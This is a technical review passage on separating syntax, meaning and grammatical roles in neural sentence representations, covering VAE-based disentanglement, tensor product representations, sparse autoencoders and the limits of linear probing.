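Another option is to give the syntactic encoder different input. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Induced Syntactic-Semantic Spaces in Transformer-Based Variational AutoEncoders*, encoded the words with BERT and the parse tree with a graph neural network, which passes information along the tree's links. GPT-2 then generated the sentence from both vectors.

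They measured leakage by training a linear probe to predict parse-tree depth from each vector. The table gives accuracy and F1 on short explanatory sentences, as percentages. The first system adapts Bao and colleagues' tree-prediction loss.

| Syntactic encoder | Accuracy, syntax vector | Accuracy, meaning vector | F1, syntax vector | F1, meaning vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with a tree-prediction loss | 40 | 40 | 43 | 41 |
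| Second BERT, reading the written-out tree | 43 | 35 | 44 | 42 |
| Graph convolutional network | 49 | 12 | 54 | 30 |
| Graph transformer | 51 | 38 | 48 | 47 |

Even with training to predict the tree, the syntactic vector evidently held no more information about depth than the meaning vector. The graph transformer appears to do better on accuracy, but its two vectors have almost equal F1 scores. Only the graph convolutional network shows a wide gap between the vectors on both measures. But it reconstructed sentences badly, with a BLEU score of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for an undivided Optimus.

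Separating the inputs can be useful even when the separation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues added the graph transformer's syntactic vector to GPT-2's queries and the meaning vector to its keys and values, which raised BLEU to 0.65. Optimus had turned *a bee is a kind of living thing* into *a frog is a kind of amphibian*, which kept the common sentence pattern but lost the content. The researchers suggest that a separate syntactic vector leaves the meaning vector more room for information about individual words. They expect some overlap between the two vectors because they count word order as part of a sentence's meaning.

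### Verbs that link form and meaning

Verbs give a more basic reason to expect overlap. English allows both *Janet broke the cup* and *The cup broke*, but it allows *Margaret cut the bread* and not *The bread cut*. A common explanation is that "break" describes what happens to the cup, while "cut" also implies someone or something doing the cutting. Similarly, one can spray paint on a wall or spray the wall with paint, but one can pour water into a bowl and not pour the bowl with water. If a verb's meaning helps determine which structures it can appear in, then a vector that fully specifies the meaning also carries information about syntax.

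Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018), in *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, found that classifiers given older word and sentence vectors could recover some restrictions on which structures a verb allows, but not others. Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, repeated the word-level test with linear probes on BERT and three related models. They scored the probes by a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always giving the same answer. For the structure in *sprayed paint on the wall*, the score rose from 0.25 with the older vectors to 0.97 with BERT. A control task with random labels indicated that the linear probe wasn't just memorising verbs.

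However, the control does not rule out another explanation. Yi and colleagues made each verb's vector by averaging its hidden states over grammatical example sentences. The vector for "break" could therefore include context from *The cup broke*, while the vector for "cut" could not include context from *The bread cut*, because that sentence is ungrammatical. The probe may have identified the permitted structures from those contexts instead of from the verb's meaning. Its weaker results in the lower layers, where hidden states contain less information from the context, are consistent with this.

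Syntax and meaning depend on each other in language, whatever the probe was detecting. An adversary that removed every trace of syntax from a meaning vector would also remove part of what distinguishes "cut" from "break". Word substitution has a similar problem. Only some verbs fit the structure of *She gave him a book*, and many of them describe a transfer, so sentences that share a structure are likely to share some meaning too.

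### Subtracting syntax or meaning

Complete independence may be impossible, but a model could still encode most of its syntax and meaning in different directions. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* tests this in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each sentence vector X, the researchers averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags to get a syntactic direction S. They averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic direction T. They then removed one direction at a time, as in

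X − (X·S / |S|²) S

and tried to identify the tag sequence with a linear classifier and to find the sentence's paraphrase among its three nearest neighbours. The table gives success rates at the best layer.

| Direction removed | Tag sequence (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Semantic | 85 | 66 |
| Syntactic | 10 | 90 |
| Semantic, from an unrelated sentence | 85 | 83 |
| Syntactic, from an unrelated tag sequence | 81 | 85 |

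Removing syntax or meaning damaged only the task that relied on it, and removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. In a broader comparison of which sentences were neighbours, however, removing meaning barely affected the similarity between sentences with the same structure, while removing syntax made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning, though the paraphrase search suggests the opposite.

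The sentences had at most ten words, and the two directions together accounted for no more than about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the middle layers. Each tag sequence also has its own direction, so the result doesn't identify one subspace that holds syntax for every sentence.

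## Separating subjects, verbs and objects

Even a clean split between syntax and meaning would leave all the participants in an event in one variable. A finer split would give the subject, the verb and the object their own latent variables. Someone could then change the subject of *a woman is talking on a train* without changing the rest, except where grammar requires it, as when a plural subject needs "are" instead of "is".

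Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020), in *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, tried to learn such variables without role labels, parses or paraphrases. Their VAE had 48 latent variables, arranged in three levels. When they changed these one at a time, they found that one mainly affected the verb, another the subject, another the direct object and another the prepositional object. Swapping the direct-object variable between *a boy is holding a ball* and *a man is holding a sign* gave *a boy is holding a sign* and *a man is holding a ball*. The verb was harder to isolate. Swapping its variable between *a young boy is playing with a ball* and *a little girl jumps on a bike* gave *a man is singing in a park* and *a little girl is playing in a park*.

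*Towards Unsupervised Content Disentanglement in Sentence Representations via Syntactic Roles* (2021) introduced their next model, the attention-driven VAE (ADVAE), which dropped the levels and used only four or eight latent variables. Felhi describes it in detail.

### How each variable gathers its words

In a translation model, cross-attention lets each word of the output draw on the words of the source sentence. ADVAE replaces the output words with a fixed number of learned vectors, which are the same for every sentence. Each vector acts as a query, and the words of the sentence supply the keys and values. If the first query matches "a woman" much better than the other words, its result comes almost entirely from that phrase. Two more maps turn each query's result into the mean and standard deviation of one latent variable. The decoder then uses cross-attention to draw on the latent variables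 as it chooses each word.

Felhi hypothesised that the main grammatical roles account for much of the variation between simple sentences, and that a VAE would therefore tend to give them separate variables, even though nothing in this design is specific to subjects or verbs. Attention makes it easy to collect a whole phrase in one variable. The KL penalty is summed over the variables, so it is larger when the same subject is stored twice than when it is stored once. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that assumptions of this kind are necessary. They favour a split by role but do not guarantee it, and a split by position in the sentence might satisfy them equally well.

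### Changing one variable and parsing the result

To measure the separation, Felhi generated sentences from 2,000 random sets of latent variables, and then did the following for each variable:

1. He replaced its value with a new random one, kept the others fixed, and generated the sentence again.
2. An automatic parser identified the verb, subject, direct object and prepositional object in both sentences.
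3. For each role r and variable l, he calculated Γ(r, l), the share of sentence pairs in which the words filling the role had changed.

He left out pairs in which either sentence lacked the role, because whether a sentence has a direct object depends mostly on its verb.

The score for a role is the gap between the two most influential variables, l₁ and l₂:

Γ(r, l₁) − Γ(r, l₂)

If one variable changes the subject 90% of the time and the next most influential changes it 30% of the time, the subject scores 0.6. The scores for the four roles add up to at most 4. Like the mutual information gap (MIG), the score doesn't fall when one variable controls several roles, so Felhi also counted how many different variables had the most influence on at least one role. The table gives averages over several training runs with β = 0.4.

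| Model | Total score | Variables that lead for some role |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent VAE | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Transformer VAE without cross-attention | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| ADVAE, four variables | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| ADVAE, eight variables | 0.80 | 3.0 |

The recurrent VAE had the highest total, but usually because one or two variables influenced all the roles. It also stored very little in its code, with a KL term of 1.2 compared with 27.9 for the four-variable ADVAE. The second baseline spread the roles over different variables, but none of these had much more influence than the others. Only ADVAE did reasonably well on both measures.

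However, some of ADVAE's lead over the baselines may come from the size of its variables. Each of its four variables was a vector of 192 numbers, while each baseline variable was a single number. As with MIG, a baseline that spreads one role over several numbers gets a lower score.

### Objects and word order

Most of ADVAE's total came from two of the four roles. The next table breaks down the scores for the four-variable version. The encoder score uses attention instead of regenerated sentences. It is how often a variable's highest attention weight falls on a word in a given role. The last column is a baseline that locates each role by its usual position in the sentence.

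| Role | Decoder | Encoder | Position baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Subject | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Direct object | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Prepositional object | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

In the model that Felhi examined most closely, direct and prepositional objects shared a variable, which is why only three variables rank first across the four roles. The decoder scores for objects are close to zero because changing other variables altered the objects almost as often as changing the top-ranked one.

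ADVAE's encoder found subjects slightly less reliably than the position baseline did, so its attention gives no evidence that it used anything except their place near the start of the sentence. The 2020 model also seems to rely on position. Its subject variable attended almost exclusively to positions 1 to 3 and its verb variable to positions 3 to 5, largely regardless of the words there. The evidence that ADVAE tracks roles is better for verbs and prepositional objects, where it clearly beat the baseline.

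Swapping variables between sentences shows what the scores mean in practice. Exchanging the subject variables of *a woman is talking on a train* and *people are sitting on the beach* gave *people are talking on a train* and *a woman is sitting on the beach*, with the right form of "be" in each. Exchanging the verb variables turned the second sentence into *people are talking on a beach*, but the first became *a woman is standing on a train*, with "standing" instead of "sitting". Exchanging the object variables of the train sentence and *a man is playing with his dog* produced *a man is playing the guitar with a goal* and *a woman is performing a trick*.

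Felhi calls these extra changes co-adaptation. ADVAE's prior treats the latent variables as independent, so random sampling can pair a verb with an object that makes no sense with it, and the decoder alters one of them to produce a likely sentence. On this view, the code may keep the roles separate even when the output doesn't, but the decoder score can't distinguish this from a code that mixes the roles. A version of ADVAE whose variables could depend on one another scored lower, although it should have needed less correction, and its results varied a great deal between training runs.

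The training sentences were also very simple. Felhi used 90,000 from SNLI, a dataset of descriptive sentences that average about nine tokens. Most follow the pattern of *people are running through the streets*, where the subject is also the agent and the first phrase. The "subject variable" could therefore be an agent variable or a first-phrase variable, and Felhi didn't score passives separately.

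On Yelp reviews, which are about as long but much more varied, ADVAE's total fell from 0.84 to 0.22. Some of the drop comes from the measurement, because the rules for finding roles assume that each sentence has a main verb, and some sentences in the reviews don't, such as *terrible.* Felhi and colleagues' QKVAE, which stores syntax in a separate variable, reached 0.87 on the same reviews. This suggests that ADVAE's variables encoded sentence structure along with the words.

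### Regions for roles and their contents

Another approach uses role labels in training. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes the meaning of a sentence as a set of pairs, each joining a semantic role to the word that fills it. ARG0 is roughly the agent and ARG1 is roughly the patient. For example, *Animals require oxygen for survival* contains the pairs ARG0–animals, verb–require, ARG1–oxygen and purpose–survival.

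Zhang proposes that each pair corresponds to a convex cone in the latent space, a region that contains αv + βw for any vectors v and w inside it and any positive α and β. A sentence's vector lies where the cones of all its pairs overlap. This can be tested by adding sentence vectors. The vectors for *animals require food for survival* and *animals require warmth for survival* are both in the cone for ARG0–animals, so their sum should be too, and it should decode to a sentence about animals. Subtracting one from the other could give a vector outside the cone.

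Zhang tested this on short science explanations with a version of Optimus, the VAE that joins a BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder. During training, the model received the sequence of role labels along with the words. Sentences decoded from points near the sum of two sentence vectors included *animals eat plants* and *animals produce milk*. Subtracting the vector of one sentence about water from that of another led to sentences about quartz and igneous rock.

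Across many sentence pairs, addition preserved the shared role and word more often than subtraction did, as predicted. But for some role–word pairs, addition preserved them less than half the time. If the regions were exact cones, it would preserve them every time. Zhang attributes this to the small number of sentences that share a given pair, and reports that the regions overlap considerably.

### Moving a sentence from one region to another

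If the regions are real, it should be possible to change a sentence's verb by moving its vector from one region to another. Zhang's method, guided traversal, works as follows:

1. Train a decision tree to tell the vectors of sentences with "causes" from those with "means". Each branch of the tree tests one coordinate, for example whether coordinate 21 is at most −0.035.
2. Find the shortest path through the tree between the two verbs.
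3. Change the coordinates on the path one at a time, so that each passes the test for the new verb, and decode the vector after every change.

The decision tree is a kind of probe, and decoding the altered vector shows whether the decoder responds to the information the probe found. Out of 100 sentences with "cause", 71 ended up with "mean". Other words in the sentence could change too. For *fire causes chemical change*, the eighth step gave the intended *fire means chemical change*, but later steps gave *combustion means burning* and finally *fire is corrosive*.

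Zhang also used the classifier's accuracy to measure how well the regions separate. It was 0.87 for "causes" and "means", but only 0.58 for telling conditional sentences from simple ones, so sentence structure was much harder to find than the choice of verb. For "water" and "something" as ARG1, accuracy was 0.95, but this is less impressive given that recall was 0.48. If that recall refers to one of the two classes, that class makes up at most about a tenth of the examples, and always guessing the other class would be right at least 90% of the time.

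### Sharpening the regions with an invertible network

To reduce the overlap, Zhang added an invertible neural network, which maps each vector to a new one from which the original can be recovered exactly. The autoencoder, again made from BERT and GPT-2, stayed frozen. One version of the network learned without labels to map all the sentence vectors onto a standard Gaussian. The other used labels and gave each role–word pair its own Gaussian, centred on the pair's average vector and with a variance of 0.4 instead of 1. To edit a sentence, one changes its new vector, runs the network backwards and passes the result to the decoder.

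The table shows how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could tell the regions apart. The first two rows give accuracy and the last gives F1, all as percentages.

| Regions | Optimus | Invertible network, no labels | Invertible network, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARG0: human, animal, plant or something | 97.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| Verb: are, cause, is or require | 91.1 | 86.9 | 92.2 |
| "Animal" as ARG0, ARG1 or ARG2 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.7 |

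The last row comes closest to testing roles, since the word is the same and only its role differs. The labels raised every score, but by at most about one point over Optimus, which already separated these regions well. With naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, the gain for ARG0 was larger, from 93.4 to 97.8.

The effect is easier to see in the sentences between two endpoints. Zhang moved in equal steps from *humans require freshwater for survival* to *animals require food to survive*. Optimus lost the shared verb "require" in sentences such as *humans eat plants for food*, while the network trained with labels kept it at every step. Zhang also measured how direct such paths were by dividing the distance in meaning between the endpoints by the total distance covered in the steps. The network trained with labels scored 0.28 and Optimus 0.22. The plain autoencoder scored 0.26 without any invertible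 network, so most of the advantage over Optimus came from the autoencoder.

All of these sentences come from science explanations, and Zhang notes that sentences with complex clauses and idioms remain untested. Zhang's labels determine where each vector should go. In Carvalho and colleagues' LangVAE toolkit, the role labels were only an extra input to the encoder, which may be why they brought no consistent improvement.

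### What a purpose-built model can show

ADVAE's decoder can access the original sentence only through the latent variables. If changing one of these variables changes the subject, the decoder must be using that variable, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show. An ordinary language model, however, keeps a vector for every token at every layer, and nothing in its training forces it to store the subject separately. ADVAE's success therefore doesn't show that BERT or a GPT-style model stores grammatical roles separately. Zhang starts from the view that ordinary transformers spread features such as "subject–animal" over many entangled parameters rather than holding them as independent variables.

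The invertible network is an intermediate case, because it works on vectors from a frozen model. Because it is reversible, it can't add information about a sentence that the vector lacked. But it learned from role labels how to arrange that information, so the tidy regions result partly from the network's training, just as a probe's predictions can result partly from its own. The frozen model was also an autoencoder that compresses each sentence into one vector, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden states of an existing language model can be broken down into words and their roles.

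The researchers who build these models can reasonably reply that they are not trying to explain ordinary language models. Felhi distinguishes explanations of an existing black box from models that are explainable by design, and places his own work in the second group. Researchers can inspect such a model through its attention weights and the sentences it generates, without a probe. Zhang wants precise control, such as being able to replace "animal" with "bird" in *animal requires oxygen for survival* as one step in an argument, without otherwise changing the meaning.

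Separating subjects, verbs and objects may make a model worse at predicting text. On the SNLI sentences, Felhi's upper bound on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 36 for the four-variable ADVAE and 21 for the recurrent VAE. He cautions that the bound is probably less tight for a model that stores more in its latent variables, so the true gap may be smaller.

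## Rebuilding hidden states from words, roles and sparse features

Felhi and Zhang trained their models to give subjects, verbs and objects separate places in the code. To test whether an ordinary network already does something similar, a researcher can write a formula that computes a vector from the words of a sentence and their roles. If this vector is close to the network's real hidden state, and the network behaves the same when the vector replaces that state, the formula captures how the network stores the sentence.

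Rebuilding a hidden state is a harder test than probing, because the formula has to account for nearly all of the state, or at least for whatever affects the output.

### Binding words to roles

The simplest formula adds up one vector per word. Like the averaged word vectors in Chen and colleagues' model, this sum is the same for *The dog chased the cat* and *The cat chased the dog*. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy, the tensor product representation. It gives each role a vector too, and represents the sentence by

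T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is the vector of a filler, here a word, and rᵢ is the vector of the role it occupies. The outer product ⊗ gives a matrix with a row for each number in fᵢ and a column for each number in rᵢ, and each entry is the product of the two numbers.

Suppose the word vectors are dog = (2, 1), chased = (1, 1) and cat = (0, 3), and the role vectors are subject = (1, 0, 0), verb = (0, 1, 0) and object = (1, 0, 1). Binding "cat" to the object role gives a matrix with rows (0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 3). Adding the matrices for all three words gives T.

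| | The dog chased the cat | The cat chased the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the words | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| T, first row | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
| T, second row | (4, 1, 3) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Subject recovered from T | (2, 1), dog | (0, 3), cat |

Recovering a word from T is called unbinding. It needs a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the role in question and 0 with every other role. For the subject, u = (1, 0, −1) works. Multiplying T by u leaves only the subject's vector, since

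Tu = Σᵢ fᵢ (rᵢ · u) = f_subject

In the first sentence this gives 2 − 0 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is "dog". Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

A network has no reason to lay out its hidden states as a neat matrix, so researchers flatten T into a vector and allow for a linear map:

h ≈ W vec(T) + b

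Training adjusts W, b and the word and role vectors to minimise the squared distance between the rebuilt and real hidden states. The researcher normally has to choose the roles in advance.

An alternative formula gives each combination of word and role its own unrelated vector, one for "dog as subject" and another for "dog as object". This also distinguishes the two sentences, but it can't predict the vector for a new combination. A tensor product can, because it computes that vector from the known vectors for the word and the role.

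### Recurrent networks and learned roles

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tried this on networks that read up to six digits, compress them into one vector and write them out again. They fitted the formula under several role schemes, passed the resulting vectors to the network's own decoder, and counted how often the decoder still produced the right digits.

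For a network that reads from left to right, the decoder was right 87% of the time when a digit's role was its position from the left, 11% when it was its position from the right, and over 99% when it combined both. A network built around tree structures fitted only roles based on position in the tree. These failures show that the formula is too rigid to fit whatever it is given. No scheme worked well for a third network that reads in both directions.

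Networks trained on real sentences gave a much weaker result. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to four sentence encoders and found that giving every word the same role, which just sums the word vectors, worked almost as well as giving words different roles. As a fraction of the error on random vectors, InferSent's error was 0.19 with a single role and 0.16 with tree positions. They suggested that these encoders store a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure.

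A poor fit may also mean that the researcher guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore trained a second network to assign roles. They analyzed a recurrent network that turns commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into "turn left, turn left, jump". The best hand-written scheme preserved the correct output 44% of the time, while the learned roles preserved it 95% of the time.

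The learned roles were interpretable. In commands joined by "after", one role marked the last word before "after" and another marked the last word of the whole command. Those are the positions where "twice" or "thrice" can appear, so the decoder needs to find them. When Soulos and colleagues subtracted "opposite" in its role from the vector and added "around", the network usually carried out the new command.

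On the four sentence encoders, however, learned roles gave no evidence of compositional structure either. Soulos and colleagues mention a more encouraging result from Jawahar and colleagues (2019), who found that roles based on tree position fitted the vector of the special token BERT uses to represent a whole sentence better than the other hand-written schemes did.

### Subjects and objects in template sentences

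In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) applied the formula to current models. They filled one template with 77 occupations and five verbs, giving 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences such as *the carpenter will see the magician*. Three models were embedding models, which are trained to represent a text as one vector. The other three were GPT-style language models, for which they used the last layer's hidden state at the full stop, the first token after the last word. The table shows R², the share of variance explained, for test sentences.

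| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

With one fixed template, the formula amounts to adding a contribution each from the subject, verb and object. The 26% to 36% it misses in the language models probably reflects how the words affect each other, such as what "teach" adds when the object is a student.

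Unbinding is a linear operation, so the fitted formula can also be turned into a linear probe. Zhang and McCoy did this in three steps:

1. They approximately reversed W to recover T from the hidden state.
2. They multiplied T by the unbinding vector for the subject, verb or object.
3. They compared the result with the vector of every word in the vocabulary and chose the best match.

The next table compares these constructed probes with probes trained in the usual way. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time for nouns and 20% for verbs.

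| Model | Role | Trained probe (%) | Constructed probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| | Verb | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| | Object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| | Verb | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| | Object | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The constructed probes for subjects and objects use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they unbind. Zhang and McCoy take this as a sign that separately trained probes may also rely on shared word representations.

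The accuracies alone don't establish that, because there are only 82 different words and each word vector in the formula has at least 128 numbers. W therefore has enough freedom to send every combination of word and role to an unrelated vector, as the rival formula does. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and McCoy kept seven nouns out of subject position and seven others out of object position while fitting the formula. For the embedding models, average R² was 0.95 on sentences with the missing combinations and 0.97 on ordinary test sentences. The formula could not have predicted "referee as subject" from "referee as object" if the two were unrelated.

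In experiments with digits, a linear probe also often failed to recover information that the network was using. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, learned to reverse sequences of six digits perfectly, and its decoder still reversed them over 99.9% of the time when given the formula's vectors. A trained linear probe identified the first digit only 59% of the time, and the constructed probe 57%. The hidden state has 256 numbers and the flattened T has 4,096, so a linear map can't always undo the compression.

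### Word order or grammatical role?

In every template sentence, the subject is both the second word and the agent, and the object is the last word. Zhang and McCoy's "subject" role could therefore stand for either the second word or the agent, and the same doubt applied to ADVAE's subject variable. The template has no relative clauses or adjectives that would distinguish the two, and Zhang and McCoy leave more variable structures to future work.

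In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) included more varied sentences, such as *The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer*. They trained a decoder to write out the sentence from the hidden state at the full stop in seven language models, then gave it the formula's vectors instead. They defined a word's role either as its position counted from both ends of the sentence or as the chain of dependency labels between the word and the root of the tree. Positions fitted consistently and substantially better, and the researchers concluded that the hidden state at the full stop mainly encodes word order. This makes the second-word reading of the template results more plausible.

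The decoder also did better with the formula's vectors than with the real hidden states it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the sentences exactly from the formula's vectors and 71% from the hidden states. The researchers suggest that the hidden states fit the formula only roughly, and that the formula gives a cleaner version of the same structure.

In the same 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-OSS to do six tasks, including turning active sentences into passives, and replaced its hidden states for the input with ones computed from the formula. Roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", worked better than word positions. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

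They could also move a word to another role. Starting from *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, 90% succeeded. Edits based on word order but not sentence structure mostly failed, so the model was not relying on position alone.

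All of these tests need a list of roles, or at least the assumption that the hidden state consists of words in roles. Nobody has such a list for everything a language model encodes in ordinary text.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds hidden states from parts, but it learns the parts without being told what they are. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of feature values z, and its decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂:

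z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ makes most of the values zero. Each remaining value multiplies one learned direction from W_dec, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. One version of the loss is

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active feature. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values. If K = 2 and the encoder's scores for four features are 3, 0.5, −1 and 2, the SAE keeps the 3 and the 2, and x̂ is the constant plus three times the first feature's direction and twice the fourth's.

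Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why an SAE can have far more features than the hidden state has dimensions. A large collection of text involves a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. A VAE usually has a short code instead, and its KL penalty pulls that code towards a prior. An SAE has no prior and, unlike a probe, needs no labels. It does assume that the underlying features are sparse, and nothing guarantees that they match a linguist's categories.

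Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew out of dictionary learning, which also writes vectors as sparse sums of learned directions. Arora and colleagues applied dictionary learning to fixed word vectors in 2018 and showed that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of directions for its senses. In 2021 Yun and colleagues extended the approach to the hidden states of transformers. Both groups searched for the best sparse code for each vector separately. An SAE instead computes the code in one pass through a trained encoder, which makes it practical for very large numbers of hidden states.

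The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked instead at the output words that each feature makes more likely. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two sizes of Gemma 2 had such a coherent set of words. The share depends on their thresholds, but it suggests that many features do something that a short description of the texts that activate them most strongly would miss.

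An SAE can also hide structure that a tensor product makes explicit. Zhang and McCoy used their fitted formula to construct an SAE with 159 features, one for each noun as subject, each noun as object and each verb. It rebuilt the hidden states of the six models with an R² between 0.92 and 0.99. But "actor as subject" and "actor as object" appear unrelated in its feature list, although the formula derives both from the same word vector.

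### Sparse features against plain probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, the names of basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those features alone.

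With enough tries, some SAE probe will beat an ordinary probe by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using only validation data. They first chose from five standard methods, including a linear probe and an MLP on the original hidden states, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added and compared the test results. SAE probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when they were included.

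They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or making one class rare. SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement on average. Two further tests compared SAE probes directly with ordinary linear probes. The SAE probes were no better when trained on wrong labels, and often worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. Few of the tasks they describe resemble finding a subject or a dependency link, so the result applies to syntax only by analogy.

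Peng and colleagues accept these findings but argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't know in advance, such as what makes people click on a headline. In all 113 tasks, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. An ordinary probe can search the whole hidden state for that concept, while an SAE's approximation of the state has lost some information.

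In syntax, a plain probe is the natural way to look for subjects, because treebanks already label them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might reveal a distinction that no treebank marks. Researchers have also used SAE features to edit properties with well-known labels, such as grammatical number, when the aim is to change the model's output rather than classify words.

Newer work confirms that probes outperform SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares them on artificial hidden states whose true features are known, so faulty labels can't explain the gap, as they might with a real language model. Linear probes identified the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of probing tasks, but improves on them only marginally on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and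 colleagues.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supplies a control for discovering unknown concepts, much like the random networks used to test probes. The researchers set central parts of an SAE at random, froze them and trained only the rest. Probes limited to the best feature for each concept were about as accurate with these SAEs as with fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs also did equally well on a test that edits one property of a hidden state while leaving others alone. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any given concept by chance. A feature that seems to mark passive subjects is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit of the model's grammar, unless a partly random SAE fails to produce one that works as well.

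## Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe, a tensor product or a sparse feature can describe a hidden state accurately without showing what the rest of the network does with it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny model whose hidden state stores a label Z, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model's task is to output Z. It scores the answer "0" at 0 and the answer "1" at Z − 2, then outputs the answer with the higher score, which is always "0".

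| Z | Score for "0" | Score for "1" | Model's output | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The model always outputs 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the hidden state is always right. Even the model's score for "1" reveals the label Z exactly, but the label never changes the model's answer.

Whether this model uses Z depends on what counts as its output. Changing Z never affects its choice of answer. But if the scores were turned into probabilities in the usual way, changing Z from 0 to 1 would raise the probability of "1" from 12% to 27%. Studies of whether a model uses a property therefore often measure the shift in the whole output distribution as well as accuracy.

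### Properties the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that can't help them with their task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard dataset and kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. This made tense the same in every example, so it could not help a network tell the three classes apart. They made one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

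For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of the full dataset, matched in size. The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states into one sentence vector. Guessing would score 50%. The first two columns of results are for networks that started from GloVe word vectors, and the last two are for networks that started from random vectors.

| Property | GloVe, property varies | GloVe, property constant | Random, property varies | Random, property constant |
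|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant while training the model barely changed how well a probe could predict it. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors, but even without them the probes beat guessing by 13 to 19 points. The probes couldn't have done this by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data.

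In a second experiment, the networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half the strings had a "c" inserted at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less well, so spare capacity may partly explain why the networks encoded it at all.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require. They don't quite show that the network doesn't use the property, because Ravichander and colleagues did not change the tense in a hidden state and check whether the answer changed.

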